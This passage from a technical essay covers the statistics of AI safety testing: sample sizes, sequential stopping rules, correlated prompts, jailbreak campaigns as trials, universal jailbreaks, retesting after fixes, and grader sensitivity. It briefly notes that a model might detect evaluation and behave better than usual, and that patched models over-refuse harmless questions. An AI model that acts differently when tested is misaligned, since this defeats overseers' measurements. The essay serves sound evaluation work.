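Pooling also makes a single dangerous category harder to detect. De Abreu Nunes and colleagues note that in adverse-event models, a lone signal among events that show none will "lose strength". In the simplified example, suppose one category has a true failure rate of 1%. The partial-pooling limit reaches 1% only if the category has at least 13 failures in 500 prompts, although the expected number is five. The limit would therefore be too low in about 99.8% of evaluations. A full hierarchical model would do better, because its estimate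 of τ would rise when one category stood out. But one or two failures in that category and none elsewhere would be little evidence for a higher τ.

Pooling assumes that the categories are exchangeable, meaning that the analyst has no reason, before the test, to expect a higher failure rate in one than in another. This can be reasonable in a basket trial, which tests one drug on several diseases with the same genetic change. It is harder to defend for hazard categories when the developer has put extra effort into preventing help with weapons, or when a category such as medical advice has a much stricter definition of failure. The analyst can relax the assumption by giving each category some prior probability of having a failure rate unrelated to the others. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* (2023) proposes a modified version of this method. After a test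 with no failures, however, that probability also depends mostly on the analyst's judgment.

Statisticians can restore the error guarantee by adjusting the decision rule. A 2024 tutorial, *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*, describes how to specify the hierarchical model, set a rule for each endpoint and then check the chance of at least one false success. But *Power gains* finds that under strict error control, borrowing information typically doesn't make a good treatment more likely to pass. For hazard categories, this follows from Berger's worst case, in which one category's failure rate is just over the limit and the others never fail. A rule that accepted weaker evidence for that category because the others had no failures would pass it too often.

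Pooling is therefore better suited to a developer's internal work than to published safety claims. It can help the developer estimate typical failure rates or decide which categories to test further, as long as people also look at the raw counts. For a public claim about the total, the bound from the overall count already uses all 6,000 prompts and doesn't assume that the categories resemble one another.

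## Deciding how many prompts each category needs

The bounds so far took the number of prompts as given. A developer planning a test starts with the limit it hopes to claim and works out how many prompts could support it. If the test has too few prompts, the developer can't make the claim even if the model passes every one, and a slightly larger test still rejects most safe models.

### Sample sizes for four limits

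If a category passes only with a clean record, the developer needs enough prompts that a model exactly at the limit L would get through them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − L)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − L), or about 3/L.

For 12 simultaneous bounds, 0.05/12 replaces 0.05, and the number rises to about 5.48/L.

| Limit | Prompts for one category | Prompts per category for 12 simultaneous bounds | Total for all 12 |
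|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 546 | 6,552 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,478 | 65,736 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 54,804 | 657,648 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 548,062 | 6,576,744 |

The number of prompts needed for one category is also enough for each of the 12 categories if the developer commits to making a claim only when all 12 pass. At a limit of 1%, that takes 3,588 prompts in total instead of 6,552. The running example has 500 prompts per category, which is enough for this claim, but 12 simultaneous bounds of 1% would need 46 more per category.

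Lowering the bound on each category's failure rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many prompts. AILuminate's 1,000 prompts per category could support simultaneous bounds of 0.55% at best. For bounds of 0.001%, a developer would need millions of prompts across all categories, unless it used methods designed for rare failures.

### How often a safe model fails the test

These sizes control only the chance of false assurance. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI for safety-related uses, sizes a test by also fixing the chance of failing a system that is good enough. When 12 categories all have to pass, this second error rate can be very large.

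Suppose the limit is 1% and the model's true failure rate is 0.1% in every category, a tenth of the limit. In one category, it gets through 299 prompts without a failure with probability 0.999^299, or 74%. To pass all 12 categories it must get through 3,588 prompts, and

0.999^3588 ≈ 0.028.

The developer would reject this model in about 97 of 100 evaluations. To have an 80% chance of passing, a model would need a failure rate of about 1 in 16,000, or 1/160 of the limit.

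The remedy is to allow a few failures and enlarge the sample to match. If a category may have one failure, the developer needs enough prompts that a model at 1% would have at most one failure no more than 5% of the time, which takes 473. The safer model then passes one category with probability

0.999^473 + 473 × 0.001 × 0.999^472 ≈ 0.623 + 0.295 = 0.918,

and all 12 with probability 0.918^12, or about 36%. The same calculation for larger allowances gives:

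| Failures allowed per category | Prompts per category | Total prompts | Chance of passing one category | Chance of passing all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3,588 | 74% | 3% |
| 1 | 473 | 5,676 | 92% | 36% |
| 2 | 628 | 7,536 | 97% | 73% |
| 3 | 773 | 9,276 | 99% | 91% |

The chance of false assurance is at most 5% in every row. Slightly more than doubling the prompts raises the safe model's chance of passing from 3% to 73%, so the all-clean rule saves prompts only for a developer who expects almost no failures. With a limit of 0.1% and a model that fails 0.01% of the time, each row needs about ten times as many prompts and the chances are nearly the same.

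The number of prompts needed rises steeply as the true failure rate approaches the limit, a point *CORE-RL* (2026) also makes for policies trained by reinforcement learning. A model whose failure rate is half the limit would need about 4,000 prompts in each category, with 30 failures allowed, for an 80% chance of passing all 12. Developers who want a smaller test therefore need a model with a failure rate well below the limit, or a higher limit.

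### How much evidence a clean result gives

Kaur calls it false certification when a model with an unacceptable failure rate produces a clean record. Her table gives the chance of this for a range of rates and test sizes, of which these are a selection:

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
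| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

In one review of eight public test suites, seven had at least 299 prompts, the number needed to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5% when the true failure rate is 1 in 100. None had the 2,995 needed for a rate of 1 in 1,000. These numbers assume that the prompts are independent. If the attacker adapts, they refer to attack campaigns instead of individual prompts.

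Her second measure is the likelihood ratio of a clean result. It compares how probable the result would be under two hypotheses, an unsafe model with failure rate pᵤ and a safer one with rate pₛ:

Λ = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]^n.

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by Λ gives the odds after the test. Kaur usually sets pₛ to half of pᵤ, because a halved rate is a common claim in safety reports.

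How small Λ has to be depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model costs C times as much as delaying a safe one. Releasing the model then makes sense once the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to C. If those odds were O before the test, the clean result must have a likelihood ratio of at most 1/(C × O). With even odds and C = 100, the threshold is 0.01, so the result must shift the odds by a factor of 100. If the developer already thought the unsafe hypothesis ten times less likely than the safe one, a factor of 10 would do. Kaur computes how many clean prompts each shift takes:

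| Shift in the odds towards safety | pᵤ = 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

She assumes that a developer can feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. Within that limit, no clean benchmark can even double the odds for a category with a failure rate below about 1 in 70,000. She argues that developers should rely on other evidence for those categories instead of building larger benchmarks.

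The number of prompts required grows with the logarithm of the cost of error, C. Raising C from 100 to 10,000 therefore only doubles the requirement, from 915 prompts to 1,829 at a 1% failure rate of concern. Lowering that failure rate by the same factor of 100 raises the requirement a hundredfold. Severity therefore affects the budget mainly through the failure-rate limit a developer sets for each category.

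Showing that a new model is safer than its predecessor is harder than bounding its failure rate. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The eight suites would have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting it.

### When a clean record outweighs one failure

Kaur also compares a clean record with a record that has exactly one failure. People who distrust benchmarks tend to assume that the single failure is always the stronger evidence. She finds that the clean record is stronger when pᵤ is above a rate of about

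ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), where r = pₛ/pᵤ,

and weaker below it. For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this crossing rate is 0.13%. The following table gives the factor by which each result shifts the odds.

| pᵤ, with pₛ half as large | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 towards safe | 6.8 towards safe |
| 0.5% | 3.7 towards safe | 1.8 towards safe |
| 0.2% | 1.7 towards safe | 1.2 towards unsafe |
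| 0.1% | 1.3 towards safe | 1.5 towards unsafe |
| 0.01% | 1.03 towards safe | 1.9 towards unsafe |

The failure always doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, because an unsafe model is twice as likely as the safer one to fail on a given prompt. But the other 519 prompts produced no failures, which lowers the odds. When pᵤ is 1%, an unsafe model would average 5.2 failures and a safer one 2.6, so a record with only one failure still favors the safer model. "Outweighs" is therefore slightly misleading at the top of the table, where both results favor the safer model and the clean one favors it more strongly.

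The crossing rate depends on which two hypotheses are compared. Suppose pᵤ is 0.2%, but the safer model fails a tenth as often instead of half as often. A clean record then shifts the odds towards safe by a factor of 2.6, and a single failure shifts them towards unsafe by a factor of 3.9. With the same prompts and the same pᵤ, a failure is now stronger evidence than a clean record, instead of weaker. If the safer model never fails, a single genuine failure rules that hypothesis out. The choice also changes the sample size. At a pᵤ of 1%, a hundredfold shift takes 509 prompts when the safer model fails a tenth as often, compared with 915 when it fails half as often. A developer who reports a likelihood ratio therefore has to report both failure rates, preferably chosen before the test.

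None of this applies to whether a model can produce some dangerous output at all. One reproduced failure is enough to show that it can, and Kaur notes that even a very long clean record provides almost no evidence on the question.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed number of prompts should choose which claim to make before dividing them among categories. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) makes this point about comparing two AI systems on a weighted average over several kinds of task. If only the average matters, the evaluator can treat all the results as one stream. Computing a separate guarantee for each kind of task and adding them up to get the average makes the interval at least √J times as wide in a simple case with J equal groups. With 12 groups, the interval is at least about 3.5 times as wide, and narrowing it to the single-stream width takes at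 least 12 times as many trials.

An equal split is best for a claim about the worst category when all categories share one limit, because the least-tested category sets the bound. If the limits differ, each category needs prompts in inverse proportion to its limit. Suppose the two weapons categories in the running example have a limit of 0.2% and the other ten have a limit of 1%. Clean records on 1,497 prompts in each weapons category and 299 in each of the others would be enough. That is 5,984 prompts in total, which is within the 6,000 the developer already planned to run.

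Some developers may have no fixed limits but can say roughly how much worse one harm is than another. They can reasonably choose prompt counts that minimize the sum of the clean-record bounds, weighted by severity. Because the bound for n prompts is about 3/n, the best number of prompts is proportional to the square root of the ratio of severity to cost per prompt. If a weapons failure counts 100 times as much as any other, each weapons category gets ten times as many prompts as each other category. With 2,000 and 200 prompts, for example, the bounds are 0.15% and 1.5%. If expert graders make a weapons prompt four times as expensive, the ratio of prompts drops from ten to five.

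Statisticians who want the most precise estimate of an average use a different rule, Neyman allocation. It gives each category prompts in proportion to its weight times the standard deviation of its results, divided by the square root of the cost per prompt. The developer has to estimate the standard deviations, and the estimate is zero for any category with no failures. Applied to the main data set with equal weights and costs, the rule would assign 37% of any further prompts to the category with one failure, 63% to the category with three, and none to the other ten.

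Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, simulated estimating a model's error rate over five groups whose true error rates ran from 2% to 35%, starting from a small pilot sample. A rule that always sampled where the current estimated gain was largest had a mean squared error 5 to 79 times that of the ideal allocation. Splitting the budget equally gave at most 1.5 times the ideal error. Their own method, which draws plausible standard deviations at random so that it keeps exploring, stayed within about 15% of the ideal. They still advise minimum quotas for each group, since a method that optimizes one average can neglect a small group that matters for safety.

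Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues find that, for a dangerous task with several steps and a small risk, the most efficient test divides the trials equally among the steps that are still likely to stop the agent. It uses almost no trials on parts of the task that the agent would nearly always complete within its allowed attempts.

### Stopping early and extending a test

Suppose a developer runs 299 prompts in a category with a failure limit of 1% and finds one failure. The table of allowances shows that one failure in 473 prompts would pass, so the developer may be tempted to run 174 more. If those produce no failures, the ordinary 95% bound is just below 1%.

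The model has now had two chances to pass, which raises the chance of false assurance. A model with a true failure rate just over 1% passes the first test 5.0% of the time. In another 2.6% of evaluations, it fails exactly once in the first 299 prompts and not at all in the next 174, so the total chance of false assurance is 7.6%. If the developer is also willing to extend the test to 628 prompts and then 773, the chance rises to 9.3% and then 10.7%. If there were no limit on extensions, a model with a failure rate exactly at the limit would eventually pass.

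An ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage only when the number of trials is fixed in advance, and may lose it when the decision to stop depends on the results (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*). In a simulation of six equally good models in *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), ordinary methods for ranking them at the 5% level were wrong in under 4% of runs with a single planned look at the results, but in 30% to 51% of runs with 200 looks.

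Stopping a test early is harmless when the category already has too many failures to pass, because it never creates an extra chance of passing. Under an all-clean rule, the developer can also watch every result as it comes in, because only an unbroken run of 299 clean prompts passes and one failure ends the test for good.

Where failures are allowed, the developer can plan in advance when to check the results. For example, it could commit to passing the category if the first 350 prompts produce no failures, or if they produce exactly one and the next 164 produce none. A model just over the limit passes at the first check in 3.0% of evaluations and at the second in 2.0%, which adds up to the allowed 5%. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts passes 91% of the time, compared with 92% for the single test of 473 prompts, and needs about 390 prompts on average. Drug trials have used such plans,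 called group-sequential designs, since the 1970s.

With an anytime-valid bound, testers can check the results after every prompt, with no set schedule. One such test keeps a score that starts at 1. For a limit of 1%, each clean prompt multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. Each factor is the probability of that result at a failure rate of 0.1% divided by its probability at 1%. The category passes if the score ever reaches 20.

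If the true failure rate is 1% or higher, the score doesn't grow on average, whatever has happened so far. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 shows that the chance of such a score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore stop, continue or extend the test for any reason without raising the chance of false assurance above 5%. A category with no failures passes after 332 prompts instead of 299. With one failure it passes after 587 prompts in total, and with two after 842.

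Under this rule, a model with a 0.1% failure rate eventually passes every category, after an average of about 445 prompts per category. The fixed test with one failure allowed uses more prompts, 473 per category, and passes the same model in all 12 categories only 36% of the time. A model closer to the limit might never pass, so the developer will want to cap the number of prompts. With a cap of 842 per category, the model at 0.1% would pass all 12 in about 63% of evaluations. Testing can stop in each category independently, and the joint claim that all 12 are within the limit needs no correction, for the same reason as in a fixed test.

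The score is the likelihood ratio from Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which also has a lower boundary where testing stops with the opposite verdict. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses Wald's test to detect a fall in an AI agent's pass rate from 90% to 80%. A test with a fixed number of trials would need about 109. The sequential test needs about 52 on average if the pass rate hasn't fallen and 34 if it has.

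Some anytime-valid bounds are poorly suited to rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a general-purpose margin of √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the error allowance. This margin is no smaller when the observed failure rate is close to zero, so with δ = 5% and no failures, it takes about 32,300 prompts to fall to 1%, nearly a hundred times as many as the score needs. The boundaries for yes-or-no outcomes in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) are a better starting point.

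A developer who uses a paper's stopping rule also needs to check that the statistical guarantee still holds under it. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* proposes sampling until the bound on the clean categories falls below the limit. With the corrected rule of three, the developer can calculate the required number of prompts beforehand, so the ordinary guarantee applies. But if the bound uses the observed counts, the results determine when sampling stops, and a guarantee for a fixed number of prompts doesn't automatically hold.

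*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) raises a Bayesian objection to all of this, arguing that the reason for stopping is irrelevant because it doesn't affect the posterior. That is correct, but a developer who kept extending the test until the Bayesian limit with a uniform prior fell below 1% would still give false assurance about as often as in the example above. A developer who promises a rate of error over repeated evaluations has to account for how many times they check the results. Like the other methods here, the Bayesian method requires that the prompts come in random order and that the model stays the same during the test.

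Sequential testing can also cover harms that nobody listed. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who fixes each kind of failure as it turns up and wants to know when to stop looking. Their method bounds the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure, and the bound stays valid no matter how often the developer checks it. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it was tighter than a standard bound that is valid for only one check. The bound doesn't measure how often known kinds of failure recur, so the developer would still need the prompts in each named category.

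## Correcting for related prompts, adaptive attacks and grader errors

The sample sizes above are based on the assumptions that every prompt is an independent trial and that the grader makes no mistakes. Red-teaming rarely satisfies either assumption. Developers reword the same request many times, attackers use each reply to plan the next prompt, and automated graders miss some harmful responses. All of these can make a test that found no harmful responses look like stronger evidence of safety than it is.

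### Rewordings of the same request

Test writers often build a large prompt set from a few requests by rewording them, translating them or putting them into templates. Statisticians call each group of related prompts a cluster. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others too, so ten versions of one request provide less information than ten unrelated requests.

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. It is zero if outcomes within a cluster are unrelated and one if they are always the same. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second prompt from a cluster fails, given that the first one did. For clusters of *m* prompts, the variance of the observed failure rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

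1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, traces the method to 1960s survey research, where people in the same neighborhood tended to give similar answers.

Suppose a category's 500 prompts consist of 50 clusters, each containing ten versions of one request, with ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the prompts give about as much information as 263 independent ones. Adding more versions of the same requests helps less and less. With 100 versions of each, or 5,000 prompts, the effective sample size is only 459. It can't exceed 500 however many versions are added, so the developer would do better to write new requests.

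For close rewordings, ρ may be much higher than 0.1. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collected prompts on which small open models had given harmful answers, then generated 19 harmful variants of each, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. The unmodified models failed to refuse between 60% and 82% of the combined prompts and variants. The researchers had picked the clearest failures, which probably raises the figure, and not every reply that fails to refuse is harmful. But if ρ were 0.6, the 500 prompts would count as only about 78 independent ones.

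### Why the effective size is a heuristic

Using 263 instead of 500 in the zero-failure formula raises the upper bound for a clean category from 0.60% to 1.13%. Kaur accepts this as a rough correction but advises against publishing it as an exact bound. The Clopper-Pearson method requires a whole number of independent trials, and 263 is only the number of independent trials that would give the same variance. A zero-failure bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures, which can differ between two sets of clusters with the same variance.

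The beta-binomial model calculates that probability directly. It gives each cluster its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean *p* and parameters *a* and *b* that add up to (1 − ρ)/ρ. A cluster of *m* prompts is then clean with probability

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1).

The upper bound is the value of *p* at which all the clusters are clean in exactly 5% of evaluations.

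| 500 clean trials | ρ | Effective size | Bound from the effective size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 unrelated prompts | 0 | 500 | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 50 clusters of 10 | 0.1 | 263 | 1.13% | 0.85% |
| 20 clusters of 25 | 0.1 | 147 | 2.02% | 1.21% |
| 100 clusters of 5 | 0.5 | 167 | 1.78% | 1.31% |

The heuristic is more cautious in these examples, but the smaller bounds in the last column depend on the beta distribution being the right shape. Both methods also need a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a test with no failures because the clusters show no differences to measure. The developer has to estimate it from tests with some failures, for example on an earlier model, and should probably choose a value at the high end. Counting only one prompt from each cluster, chosen before the test, gives a bound that doesn't require ρ. With 50 clusters and no failures,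 this bound is 5.8%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for language-model tests with related questions. These estimate the correlation from the results. They work well for ordinary scores but, like the usual margin of error, shrink to zero when there are no failures. They also need many clusters, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50. In Anglin's simulations with 20 clusters of about 30 texts, one type of nominal 95% interval covered the true rate 93.0% of the time when it used the effective size, and 94.7% when it also allowed for the small number of clusters. The classifier in those simulations was right about 90% of the time, so the results may not carry over to rare failures.

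### Repeated answers to one prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an evaluator can send the same prompt several times and get different answers. These answers also form a cluster. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent answers.

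Sampling several responses per prompt also makes it easy to confuse the failure rate per prompt with the failure rate per response. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a model from 2023. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported four cases in which a response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. These cases are counted by prompt, so the observed rate is 4 in 328, or 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses and the others produced none, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Dividing four by 1,640 gives the lowest value in this range because it assumes that each of the four prompts produced only one harmful response.

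*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used repeated sampling to find occasional failures. Broadwater tested four models on about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, first with three answers per prompt and then with up to 100. Every model had fewer failure-free prompts in the longer test. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse the same prompt next time.

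Broadwater's failure rates depended strongly on what he counted as a failure. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the rate was 1.3% when he counted only harmful answers and 7.8% when he also counted other non-refusals and gibberish.

The 9,000 answers per model count as 9,000 trials for a claim about the average failure rate on exactly these 90 prompts, as long as each answer is sampled independently. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound remains valid for that average even if failure rates differ widely between prompts. For a claim about new prompts of the same kind, the answers form 90 clusters of 100. If ρ, the correlation between answers to the same prompt, were 0.25, they would be worth about 350 independent trials.

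### Campaigns and positive controls

When an attacker adapts to each reply, the whole campaign is one trial. Kaur counts a second trial only if the procedure starts again from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. If five such campaigns all fail to break the model, the upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is 45%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 failed campaigns.

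Published success rates therefore need a stated unit. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a jailbreak works "within one attempt", which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and chemical weapons. A hundred independent attempts at that rate would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once, but this figure is a poor guide to the success of a real attacker, who might repeat one useless idea or improve with every reply.

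Kaur gets more out of a few campaigns by applying her likelihood ratio to them. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign breaks an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptably safe one. An unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). She expresses this in bits, where one bit of evidence for safety halves those odds:

bits per campaign = log₂[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)].

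Her illustrative rates give these results:

| q₁ | q₀ | Bits per unsuccessful campaign | Shift towards safe after one | Shift towards safe after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 | 9 times | 59,049 times |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 | 1.5 times | 7.6 times |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | none | none |

If the unsafe model failed once in 1,000 prompts and the safer one half as often, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match the evidence from one campaign in the top row. The attack in the bottom row is just as strong, but its failure gives no evidence of safety because it breaks safe and unsafe models equally often. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that an unsuccessful attack is strong evidence of safety.

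The large numbers in the top row depend on knowing q₁ and q₀. An evaluator can measure q₁ by running the same procedure against a positive control, which is a model known to be unsafe. If the attackers can't break the control either, their failure against the tested model may only mean that they aren't very good. Measuring q₀ requires models known to be acceptably safe, which are harder to find.

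Controls need enough trials as well. Suppose all ten campaigns against an unsafe control succeed and all ten against a safe control fail. Then q₁ is at least 74% and q₀ is at most 26%, each with 95% confidence. At these bounds, an unsuccessful campaign against the tested model shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of 2.9, or about 1.5 bits.

FAR.AI, a research organization, ran the same tests on four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its attackers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. The two successes show that the attackers were competent, which makes the other two results stronger evidence than they would be alone. Grok and Gemini are still imperfect controls, because an attack that works on Grok might not work on an unsafe version of Claude. A closer control would be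 the tested model with some of its safeguards turned off. Even that control would mislead if the tested model could tell that it was being evaluated and behaved better than usual. Kaur notes that q₁ would then be too high.

### Attacks that work in every category

A universal jailbreak gets around a model's refusals in many categories at once. The UK AI Security Institute found one in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), though finding them took more expert time than before for some models and categories. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) points out that a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get answers to every request in the test set. If one attacker works through all 500 prompts in a category, finding one such jailbreak can turn every refusal into a failure.

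Multiplying probabilities across categories gives badly wrong answers when successes are correlated. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues illustrate this with two steps of a dangerous task. If every attempt succeeds when one hidden factor is present and fails otherwise, and the factor is present in a share *r* of campaigns, the chance of completing both steps is *r*, not *r*². Likewise, if 1% of campaigns find a universal jailbreak, those campaigns break all twelve categories, but assuming independence would put the probability of this near zero.

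Bonferroni's bounds, Holm's method, fixed-order testing and the worst-category bound all remain valid, because none of them assumes that categories are independent. They require a valid bound within each category, so a category attacked by five campaigns counts as only five trials, however many prompts the attackers sent. The bounds on the total rate that pool all 6,000 prompts are no longer valid, as the earlier example of shared jailbreaks showed.

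A developer can recover a bound on the total by counting each jailbreak, tried in every category, as one trial. Suppose it draws 500 jailbreaks independently, tries each on one request from each of twelve categories, and finds that none works. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.60% of such jailbreaks work in at least one category. No single category can have a higher rate than this, so the same bound covers all twelve at once. The sum of the twelve rates can be up to twelve times as high. If four of the 500 jailbreaks had worked in at least one category, the bound for every category would be about 1.8%. As with a ranking of results, the developer has to choose this method before the test.

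### Retesting after a fix

Developers usually try to fix the failures they find, then test again. If they rerun the same prompts, a clean result doesn't support any bound on the failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts in a category and a test of 500 prompts finds five failures. The developer trains the model to refuse those five prompts and reruns the test, and the model now passes every prompt. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.60%, but if the training changed nothing else, the true rate is still about 1%. The bound would be false almost every time, because the developer chose the fix to make the model pass these same prompts.

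Canesse and colleagues measured how far such fixes extend to similar prompts. They tried four methods that adjust a model's internal signals while it runs. Across four small models, the patched versions refused between 58.5% and 95.6% of the original prompts and their harmful variants. The stronger patches often made the models refuse harmless questions too. On Gemma 3 4B, one method raised refusals of harmful prompts from 18% to 87%, but it also raised refusals of similar harmless prompts from 1% to 72%.

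A new round of attacks gives a better measure of how well a repair worked. In *ARES* (2026), the share of attacks that found a vulnerability fell from 63.5% before repair to 4.3% in a second round of red-teaming, so the repair had clearly worked on much more than individual prompts but hadn't removed every weakness. To test fixes quickly, the example safety case suggests editing each discovered jailbreak into several variations and giving them to different red-teamers. That measures how well the fix generalizes, but bounding the category's failure rate still requires prompts drawn in the original way. Keeping unused prompts private, as Gray Swan does with its benchmarks, also prevents developers from training on them by accident.

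Fresh prompts alone don't solve the problem if the developer can retest indefinitely. Suppose every patched version still fails on just over 1% of prompts, and each gets a new test of 299 prompts. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 22% after five versions and about 50% after fourteen.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) examines how much testing software needs after it fails a test and is repaired. The software in question shuts down a nuclear reactor. It had to handle about 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure, which would show with 99% confidence that it failed less than once in 1,000. Some people proposed that if the software failed, engineers should fix the fault and repeat the same test as though the software were new. Littlewood and Wright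 objected that this ignores the evidence from the first failure. Under their Bayesian rule, if the software fails on the 1,000th emergency, the repaired version must handle 5,635 without a failure, more than the original test required. If it fails near the end of the first test, the requirement drops to 2,033. The rule doesn't assume that the repair made the software more reliable, but it also leaves out the possibility that the repair introduced a worse fault.

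That rule updates beliefs about the software but doesn't limit how often repeated retesting ends in false assurance. To limit this, a developer can divide the 5% among future attempts, starting with 2.5% and halving it each time. For a failure-rate limit of 1%, the first test then needs 368 clean prompts, the second 437 and the third 505, all of them new. The chance that any unsafe version passes is then at most 5%, however many times the developer tries.

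Choosing the best of several checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) causes the same error without any patching. Suppose ten checkpoints all fail on 0.7% of prompts and the developer tests each on 500 different prompts. There is about a 26% chance that at least one checkpoint passes all 500, which gives it an upper bound of 0.60%, below its true failure rate. The developer can divide the 5% error allowance by ten, which raises the bound to about 1.06%, or test the chosen checkpoint on 500 new prompts and use only those results.

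### Graders that miss failures

Let *s* be the share of harmful responses that the grader catches, called its sensitivity. If the true failure rate is *p*, the grader detects failures at a rate of s × p. A clean record puts an upper bound of 3/n on that detected rate, so the bound on the true rate is

3/(sn).

If a grader that catches 80% of failures flags none in 500 prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.75%. False alarms don't weaken this bound, because they only make it less likely that the grader flags nothing.

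Some graders catch far fewer harmful replies. The least sensitive of the eight graders compared earlier caught 10 of 26, or 38%, which would raise the bound to 1.6%. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model that checked conversations with transaction software caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people had identified. It flagged nothing in one batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With s = 0.2, the bound from 500 clean prompts rises to 3%.

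The developer has to estimate *s* from harmful responses that people have labeled, and this adds uncertainty. A simple solution is to split the error allowance. Suppose the grader catches 90 of 100 labeled failures. At 97.5% confidence, its sensitivity is at least 82.4%. Also at 97.5% confidence, the rate of detected failures after 500 clean prompts is at most 0.735%. Each statement is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so with 95% confidence both are true and the failure rate is at most

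0.735% / 0.824 = 0.89%.

The grader that caught 10 of 26 harmful responses has a lower limit on sensitivity of only 20%, which raises the bound to 3.6%. Labeling a few hundred more harmful responses would lower the bound with less work than running thousands of extra prompts.

A safe model produces few harmful responses to label, so developers may have to use responses from a positive control or write some themselves. These may be easier for the grader to detect than the tested model's own failures, which would make the estimate of *s* too high.

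### Correcting counts above zero

When a grader flags some responses, the developer also has to consider false alarms. Let *c* be the grader's specificity, the share of harmless responses that it correctly leaves alone, and *f* the share of all responses that it flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

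corrected rate = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

If a grader with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 10 of 500 responses, the corrected failure rate is 0.01/0.79, or 1.3%. The grader would have raised about five false alarms even if the model had never failed.

When failures are rare, this calculation is very sensitive to *c*. With a specificity of 98%, the same ten flags give a corrected rate of zero, and with 99.5% they give 1.9%. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 labeled harmless responses. With no flags, the formula gives zero or a negative number, so it couldn't have recovered any of the 23 defects the silent grader missed.

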